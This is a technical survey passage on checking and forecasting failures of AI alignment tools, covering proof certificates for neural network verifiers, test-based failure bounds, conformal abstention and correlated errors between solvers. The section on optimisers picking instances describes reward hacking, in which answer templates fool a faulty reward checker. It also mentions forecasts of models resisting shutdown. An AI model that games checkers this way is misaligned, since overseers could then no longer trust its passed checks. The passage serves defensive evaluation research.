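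In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer record only the case splits and leave the checker to solve the linear programs again. This suits faster verifiers, and they adapted both NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN to produce such proofs. They report that, within 1,000 seconds per problem, NeuralSAT and the new checker verified and confirmed 363 of 400 properties, compared with 70 for Marabou and its own checker. The new checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with around 20,000 for leading verifiers, but its small size is partly misleading because it relies on Gurobi for the hardest calculations. An error in Gurobi could affect both the verifier and the check.

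A faster verifier doesn't always produce more checked guarantees. In tests by Isac and colleagues, NeuralSAT reported that 135 of the collision-avoidance properties held, but only 58 of these verdicts had a proof that passed checking within the time and memory limits. PICID reported that only 95 held, but 94 of these verdicts had complete proofs that passed.

All three checkers are limited to networks with ReLU units or similar functions, so none can certify a verdict about a transformer. *TorchLean* (2026) instead proves that the verifier's own methods are correct. It covers basic methods for computing bounds, but its coverage of the full search used by α,β-CROWN was unfinished in early 2026. Verifiers that give only probabilistic guarantees have no certificates yet, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025).

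### What a certificate leaves uncovered

A valid proof shows that a formula has no solution, but someone must still check that the formula expresses the intended problem. For the Pythagorean triples problem, the program that wrote the formula has only 19 lines, so a person can check it by hand. The encoding of a large network and the property being verified is much harder to inspect.

If an encoding leaves out a condition and the formula still has no solution, adding the condition can't create one, so "unsatisfiable" remains correct. But an extra condition may be the only reason that no solution exists. So when a verifier proves a property, the proof can be trusted if the verifier searched too wide a range of inputs, but not if it searched too narrow a range. For satisfying assignments and plans, the danger is a missing condition, which is how the rota that put only one person on duty passed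 its check.

A proof may also leave out the solver's early steps. PICID simplifies the network and the property before it begins logging, and its proofs don't cover this stage. On the four benchmarks, 54 of its 558 "property holds" verdicts came from the simplification alone and had no proof. *The Refutation Gap* describes a similar omission in its own certificates, which rely on a symmetry argument that is stated but not logged.

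The proof also doesn't establish whether the property was worth proving, or whether the deployed network is the one the verifier analysed. Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors from the checker but not from the deployed network. A company that retrains or compresses the network after verification needs a new proof.

### Certificates for verdicts, plans and rewards

The table shows which outputs of the three alignment tools can have a certificate.

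| Output | What a checker would do | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to a property | Run the network on it | Exists |
| "The property holds" | Replay the cases and add up the inequalities | Exists for ReLU networks with up to a few thousand units |
| A plan | Carry out the steps in the planner's model | Exists |
| "No plan exists" or "this plan is the shortest" | Check a lower bound on the length of any plan | Exists for some planning methods |
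| "This reward explains the behaviour" | Check that the observed actions are optimal under it | Could exist, and is simple in small environments |
| "This reward is what the person wants" | Nothing, since no formal standard defines the right answer | Ruled out |

To validate the plan for updating a server, a program checks each action's preconditions in turn and confirms that the server ends up running and updated. Proving that four steps are the minimum takes more work. One way is to give every state a number, such as 4 at the start, 3 after the backup, 2 after stopping the server, 1 after the update and 0 at the goal. If no action in any state lowers the number by more than one, every plan needs at least four steps.

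A checker can test every state of this small problem, but larger problems have far too many states to check one by one. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) therefore expresses such bounds as inequalities that cover many states at once. The paper modifies A*, a standard search algorithm, to log proofs that its plans are optimal, with modest overhead. The same kind of certificate can prove that no plan exists. But unless NP equals PSPACE, some unsolvable problems have no short certificate in any format.

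When a program infers a person's reward from their behaviour, a certificate can show that the calculation is correct, but not that the person has that reward. In a small environment, a program can use Ng and Russell's inequalities to confirm that the person's policy is optimal under the inferred reward. Given a model of how the person acts, a certified MaxSAT solver could perhaps prove that no other combination of goals is more probable. Both checks assume that model is right, and the first accepts every reward that fits the behaviour. Choosing between those rewards requires new evidence about the person.

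## How can a failure region be forecast before deployment?

Many answers from alignment tools have no certificate, including a verifier's "property holds" for a transformer and any claim about what a person wants. Users can only estimate how often these answers are wrong and on which instances. To do so, they have to infer results on future instances from tests on past ones, which requires an assumption about how the two are related.

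### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a solver answers 3,000 test instances without a mistake. If it failed on a share p of all instances, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Hanley set it out in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons for operations that have done no harm so far.

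The limit holds only if the tests are drawn independently from the instances that arise in use, and if someone knows the right answer to each. If the testers notice only half of all wrong answers, 3,000 tests give as much evidence as 1,500, and the limit doubles to 0.2%.

Independence between test instances matters because verifiers' false guarantees come in clusters. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, PyRAT gave no false guarantees on the 186 planted counterexamples it could process. If these were independent tests, its rate of false guarantees on such instances would be below 1.6%. But the 186 instances come from only 23 networks, and the pooling bug in two other verifiers affected most or all instances of some networks and none of others. If a bug typically affects a whole network, PyRAT has effectively passed only 23 independent tests, and the upper limit on its rate of false guarantees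 rises to about 12%.

A 95% limit is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. Suppose one verifier has passed 3,000 tests and a newer one has passed 300. Their limits are 0.1% and 1%, but the newer verifier may well be better, and a user who multiplies each limit by the harm a failure would cause will reject it just because it is new. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such deliberate caution can backfire in later calculations. They recommend starting from a prior probability that reflects what is already known about the risk. Priors meant to express ignorance can give different estimates from the same tests. After 3,000 clean tests, one common choice gives an average failure rate of 0.033% and another gives half that.

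### Failures concentrated in one region

Suppose a solver fails on every instance in one region and nowhere else, and 0.05% of the test distribution lies in that region. Then 3,000 tests drawn from that distribution have a 22% chance (0.9995³⁰⁰⁰) of all missing the region. A tester who sees no failures concludes that the failure rate is below 0.1%, which is true of the test distribution. But if 5% of the instances the solver receives in deployment lie in the region, 5% of its answers there will be wrong.

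If no kind of instance is more than k times as common in deployment as in the tests, the failure rate in deployment is at most k times the rate in the tests. Here k is 100, so the 0.1% limit becomes 10%, and restoring the 0.1% limit would take 300,000 tests without a failure. The user also has to know k, which is difficult before the system is deployed.

Real failures can be this concentrated. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes an error that the researchers noticed while reading a model's reasoning. Asked which of two events in a text happened second, the model named the first. The researchers generated more questions of the same form, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small almost always named the first event, each failing on over 85% of the questions. Some other models had no trouble with them. Generating variations of a single failure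 is an easy way to learn whether it is isolated or part of a region.

### Mapping what the tests cover

Instance space analysis shows which kinds of instance the tests have covered and where a solver did well. Smith-Miles and Muñoz, in *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing*, describe six steps:

1. Collect instances, compute their features and run the solvers on them.
2. Keep the features most closely related to performance, and use them to place each instance as a point on a plane.
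3. Train a classifier to predict from an instance's position whether each solver will do well.
4. Outline each solver's footprint, the area where the evidence suggests it performs well.
5. Look for gaps in the map.
6. Generate instances to fill the gaps, and repeat from step 2.

A footprint has an area, a density (test instances per unit of area) and a purity (the share of instances inside it on which the solver did well). The method also draws an outer boundary from the highest and lowest values of each feature, leaving out combinations that the features' correlations make unlikely. An empty patch inside the boundary represents plausible instances that nobody has tested. A genetic algorithm can fill the patch by altering existing instances step by step until they fall inside it.

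Smith-Miles and Muñoz illustrate this with university timetabling. Of their 8,199 instances, 4,492 came from a random generator, 3,686 from a version of it adjusted to be more realistic, and only 21 from a real university, in Udine. Two leading solvers looked about equal overall, with one best on 26% of the instances, the other best on 29%, and ties on the rest. The map used seven of 32 features and placed the Udine instances far from the random ones, in an area where neither solver consistently beat the other. The classifiers recommended neither solver there. Elsewhere, when a classifier predicted that its solver would do at least as well as the other, it was right more than 91% of the time. A timetabler at Udine who trusted the overall averages would have been relying mostly on results from instances unlike their own.

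In this example, a solver "did well" if it matched or beat the other solver. To map silent failures, "did well" would have to mean giving the right answer. The footprints would also have to be much purer, since the two solvers' were about 82% pure, which would be far too low as a rate of correct answers. It would be more useful to divide the map into regions and run 3,000 tests in each, so that the rule of three applies to each region separately. With ten regions, there are ten chances for an unreliable region to pass every test by luck, so for 95% confidence in all ten limits at once, each limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.18%.

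Projecting seven features onto a plane can put very different instances at the same point on the map, so users should also compare the features themselves. Failing to measure a property that causes failures is a bigger problem. A map based on margins and unstable units would not have recorded the layer settings that triggered the pooling bug, so wrong answers would have appeared scattered among right ones for no visible reason.

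Most uses of the method so far are in optimisation and software engineering. *instancespace* (2025), which presents a software package for the method, mentions its use in knapsack problems, sports timetabling and autonomous driving. *Comparative algorithm performance evaluation and prediction for the maximum clique problem* (2025) applies it to finding the largest group of fully interconnected nodes in a graph. *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* (2023) applies it to tools that generate software tests. None of these applications maps a neural network verifier.

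*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) looks for similar gaps in tests of language models. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate concepts, to see which concepts a benchmark exercises. In one large collection of chatbot conversations, step-by-step mathematics was among the best-covered concepts and refusing inappropriate requests was among the worst. A good average score on that collection would therefore be weak evidence about refusals.

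### Extrapolating from small instances

On small instances, a slow but exhaustive method can find the right answer. A tester can therefore measure the solver's failure rate at several small sizes, fit a curve, and extend it to sizes too large to check. If the rate is 0.1% at size 10, 0.2% at 20 and 0.4% at 40, the trend gives 3.2% at 320. Measuring a rate as low as 0.1% takes many tests, because 10,000 tests would produce only about ten failures, and that number would typically vary by about three by chance.

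Extrapolating failure rates from smaller problems assumes that failures have the same cause at every size. That was false for the networks that predicted satisfiability well only near their training sizes, and for the language models whose performance collapsed beyond a critical depth of reasoning. Models of running time are also unreliable outside their training data. A tester can at least hold out the largest problems with known answers, predict their failure rate from the smaller ones, and compare the prediction with the actual rate. An accurate prediction supports extrapolating by a similar factor beyond that size, but not much further.

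When no failures occur at any small size, a tester has no failure rates to fit a curve to, but a quantity that varies continuously may still show a trend. One such quantity is the gap between a verifier's proven lower bound on the margin and the margins of sampled inputs. If the bound is sound, no input in the box can have a smaller margin. Suppose the verifier reports a bound of 0.3 and an attack finds an input in the box with a margin of 0.2. The network still classifies that input correctly, so the input isn't a counterexample to robustness, but it does refute the bound. A tester can therefore catch a faulty verifier even on robust networks, and can check whether the gap shrinks as networks grow. However, a bug confined to one type of layer would produce no gradual trend.

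### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures that have not yet occurred in testing. They use a continuous quantity called the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a language model's output to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. Because a model can give different outputs to the same query, a query that drew a harmless answer in the test may still have an elicitation probability of one in 1,000.

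The method first measures this probability p for each test query and converts it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape.

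On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 0.1% among 100 queries and 1% among 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, so the factor is two thirds. Applying that factor again for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of 4.6% for 10,000 queries and 13% for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on attempts to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 on a log₁₀ scale, or a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of 250. It also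 underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

Those errors are for the probability that a model produces one exact harmful sentence, and that probability is usually tiny. In a smaller but more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted any that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. They also tested 100,000 system prompts (instructions that set a model up for a particular job) with multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. When none of the test prompts had made the model favour the bad action, the forecast probability was off by 0.14 on average.

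A deployment can be risky even when no single query is. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one bad output is 63%. The same method can use 1,000 test queries to forecast this total risk, with an average error of 1.3 on the log₁₀ scale.

The forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which queries were in the test. The method also needs test instances with failure probabilities between zero and one. A deterministic verifier with a bug gives the same answer every time, so each instance's failure probability is either zero or one. If it is zero for all 1,000 test instances, there are no scores to fit. The method suits language models and perhaps, by analogy, planners and reward samplers that make random choices.

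### Refusing when confidence is low

A solver that returns "unknown" when it is likely to be wrong turns silent failures into visible ones. Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold for refusal so that the error rate stays within a set limit. It requires a confidence score for each answer and a calibration set of questions with known answers.

Suppose the limit is 5% and there are 999 calibration questions. The tester picks the lowest threshold at which the system answers no more than 49 of them wrongly and refuses the rest of its mistakes. The number 49 comes from

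(49 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 5%.

The extra one in each place stands for the next question, which the system might also get wrong. If that question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that the system answers it wrongly is at most 5%. This limit holds even if the confidence score is worthless, but the system will then refuse many questions.

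*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applied this to language models, using agreement among several sampled answers as the score. The method kept error rates within the limit on several question-answering datasets. It refused much less often than methods based on the model's output probabilities on a dataset with long answers, and did about as well as those methods on one with short answers.

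The 5% limit applies to all questions, including those the system refuses. If it answers only 10% of them, half of its answers can be wrong without breaking the guarantee. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) therefore gives two guarantees, one on how often the model answers and one on how often those answers are right. Across six datasets, an average of 75.0% of the answers were right, a higher share than rival methods achieved.

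A verifier could use its proven margin as the score and return "unknown" when the margin is below the threshold. A limit of 0.1% would require at least 999 calibration instances with no wrong answer above the threshold. The guarantee would also apply only on average, so it could hold even if the verifier failed on every instance of a rare type.

A distribution shift removes the guarantee. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies systems that keep learning from feedback that may be adversarial. But a silent failure produces no feedback unless someone looks for it.

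### Refusing unfamiliar instances

A shift detector compares new instances with those in the tests. The simplest kind rejects any instance whose features lie outside the tested range. Another kind measures the distance from each instance to its nearest neighbours in the test set and rejects the instance if that distance is greater than it was for 99% of comparable test instances. It therefore also rejects about 1% of ordinary instances.

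A detector can also monitor a stream of instances. In the earlier example, 0.05% of test instances and 5% of instances in use lie in the failure region. Suppose an alarm goes off at the second instance from that region. The chance that it goes off within the first 100 instances would be 0.12% if nothing had changed, but is 96% with the shift. The solver may have given some wrong answers by then, so a user who can tolerate refusals should also check instances one at a time.

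Both kinds of detector work only if some measured feature distinguishes the failure region. An alarm shows only that the earlier tests no longer apply, not that the solver is wrong.

### Disagreement between solvers

Running two solvers and refusing to answer when they disagree requires no instance features. Suppose each solver gives a wrong yes/no verdict on 5% of instances. If their errors are independent, they agree on a wrong verdict for 0.25% of instances. But if the second solver is wrong on half of the instances where the first is wrong, they agree on a wrong verdict for 2.5%, which is only half the error rate of one solver alone.

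John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a version of the same missile-defence program without communicating, and the researchers ran all the versions on a million random inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They generated 69 versions using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed an initial screen of 200 tests. At least two versions failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Every agent received the same specification, and many of the shared failures came from its hard or ambiguous parts.

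Majority voting among three versions still reduced the average number of failing inputs from 387 to 131, about a threefold improvement. About two thirds of all possible groups of three had no failures. Someone who assumed that versions fail independently would have predicted an average of less than one failing input per group, an improvement of several hundredfold.

Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models from the same company agreed slightly more often, and so did more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right,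 but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Choosing different models can reduce shared errors, depending on how the models differ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how far apart their answers were in meaning and by how poorly their answers compressed together, which reflects differences in how the models build text. Agreement on wrong answers, corrected for chance, was 0.14 both for the pairs most similar in meaning and for the least similar. By the compression measure, it fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, which still shared errors more often than chance would explain.

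Verifiers can also share code, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did with the pooling bug. Before relying on agreement between verifiers, a user should check which libraries, external solvers and encodings they share.

### When an optimiser picks the instances

All of these methods assume that nobody chooses instances because the solver fails on them. An optimiser rewarded for passing a check selects for such instances, even if it has no intention to deceive. If one candidate in 2,000 lies in the failure region, an optimiser that tries 10,000 random candidates has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that does. If it keeps whatever scores best, almost all of its later output may come from the failure region, and the 0.1% limit from testing no longer applies.

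Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, demonstrated this on a small scale with reward checkers, the programs that decide during training whether a model's answer is correct. One deliberately faulty arithmetic checker accepted an answer if the right number appeared first, even when the final answer was wrong. After a simple search over answer templates, this checker accepted 97% of the search's answers, but a stricter checker accepted only 15% of them. When Ray limited the number of tries, a search found a template that fooled the faulty checker within two tries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four in all 100. The bugs were planted and the set of templates was small, so real checkers should be harder to exploit. But an existing open-source checker also accepted all ten answers of one type that Ray's stricter standard rejected.

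Testers can respond by searching for failures themselves. Ray generated answers designed to expose common mistakes, ran a faulty and a strict checker on each, and looked at the cases where only the faulty one accepted. Each rule added to the faulty checker removed some of these cases, and in arithmetic the share of wrong answers accepted fell from 83% to 23% and then to zero. *ProbeLLM* (2026) automates the search for language model failures and groups the failures into clusters. Models with higher error rates tended to have more clusters, so a developer who repairs one cluster in a weak model should expect to find others. For SAT, Fravel and colleagues' optimiser found formulas that took far longer to solve than any in a large random sample.

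Searching for failures is worthwhile, but a search that finds nothing sets no limit on the failure rate. Heavy attacks failed to find most of the counterexamples that Zhou and colleagues planted, and the verifiers' own searches did not find most of those the attacks missed.

A search tests only the changes it is set up to make. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimiser can search the wrong attack surface, for example by varying prompts when the failure depends on something else. It can also find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use. And because the search relies on a strict checker to detect failures in the faulty one, it misses any failure caused by a mistake that both checkers make.

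Finally, the opponent may search harder than the tester did, or adapt after a repair, as newly trained attackers did against the repaired versions of KataGo. Limiting the number of attempts gives some protection, but not against a system that already has information about where the verifier fails, since it needs only one attempt. If a system has no such information and can submit only ten candidates, a failure rate of 0.1% gives it at most a 1% chance of a false pass.

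### A procedure for one verifier

Suppose a team wants to use a verifier on small ReLU networks that screen messages to a chatbot. The team could combine these methods in the order shown in the table. The last column lists where researchers have tried each step, often with a narrower aim than the team's.

| Step | What the team does | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known answers | Builds robust and non-robust instances that resemble its own networks | Verifiers |
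| 2. Features | Measures margins, bound gaps and unstable units, and records layer types and settings | Verifiers and SAT |
| 3. Map | Plots the tested instances and generates more to fill the gaps | Timetabling and other optimisation problems |
| 4. Random tests | Runs enough tests in each region to set a limit on false guarantees | Verifiers, but with far too few instances for a low limit |
| 5. Timeouts | Predicts which runs will not finish | Verifiers and SAT |
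| 6. Search for wrong answers | Attacks the networks after the verifier reports a proof | Verifiers and reward checkers |
| 7. Search for slow instances | Lets an optimiser look for inputs that cause timeouts | SAT and auction problems |
| 8. Second solver | Refuses when a verifier with different code disagrees | Verifiers, to find errors in competitions |
| 9. Refusal threshold | Returns "unknown" when the proven margin is small | Language models, with other confidence scores |
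| 10. Operating limit | Writes down where the results apply, and refuses everything else | Not tried as a complete procedure |

In step 4, only the non-robust instances count towards the limit on false guarantees, because a proof of robustness can't be false if the network is robust. The team can make non-robust instances from small networks by computing the exact robustness radius and setting ε slightly above it, as Troxell and colleagues did when they found the bug in how a verifier handled rival classes. These instances all lie close to the boundary, so the team also needs some with larger violations and some with planted counterexamples. It needs about 3,000 non-robust instances to reach a limit of 0.1% in one region, preferably each from a separately trained network.

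The limit on the verifier's error rate then has to be converted into a figure that users can act on, the share of its guarantees that could be false. Suppose the verifier gives a false guarantee on at most 0.1% of non-robust networks and proves half of the robust ones. If 10% of the networks it receives are non-robust, at most about 0.02% of its guarantees are false, but this rises to about 1.8% if 90% are non-robust. An optimiser that produces many non-robust networks can therefore make the guarantees less reliable without changing the verifier's error rate.

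The written operating limit might cover one version of the verifier on named hardware, networks of up to 4,000 parameters with no pooling layers, boxes up to a stated radius, and features within the tested ranges. It would also give the bound on false guarantees in each region, the assumed share of non-robust networks, and the attacks that found nothing. Anything outside the operating limit, including an instance whose features can't be computed, would get the answer "unknown", which would count as a rejection. A verifier update, a shift alarm, or a confirmed false guarantee would invalidate the operating limit until the team had repeated the tests.
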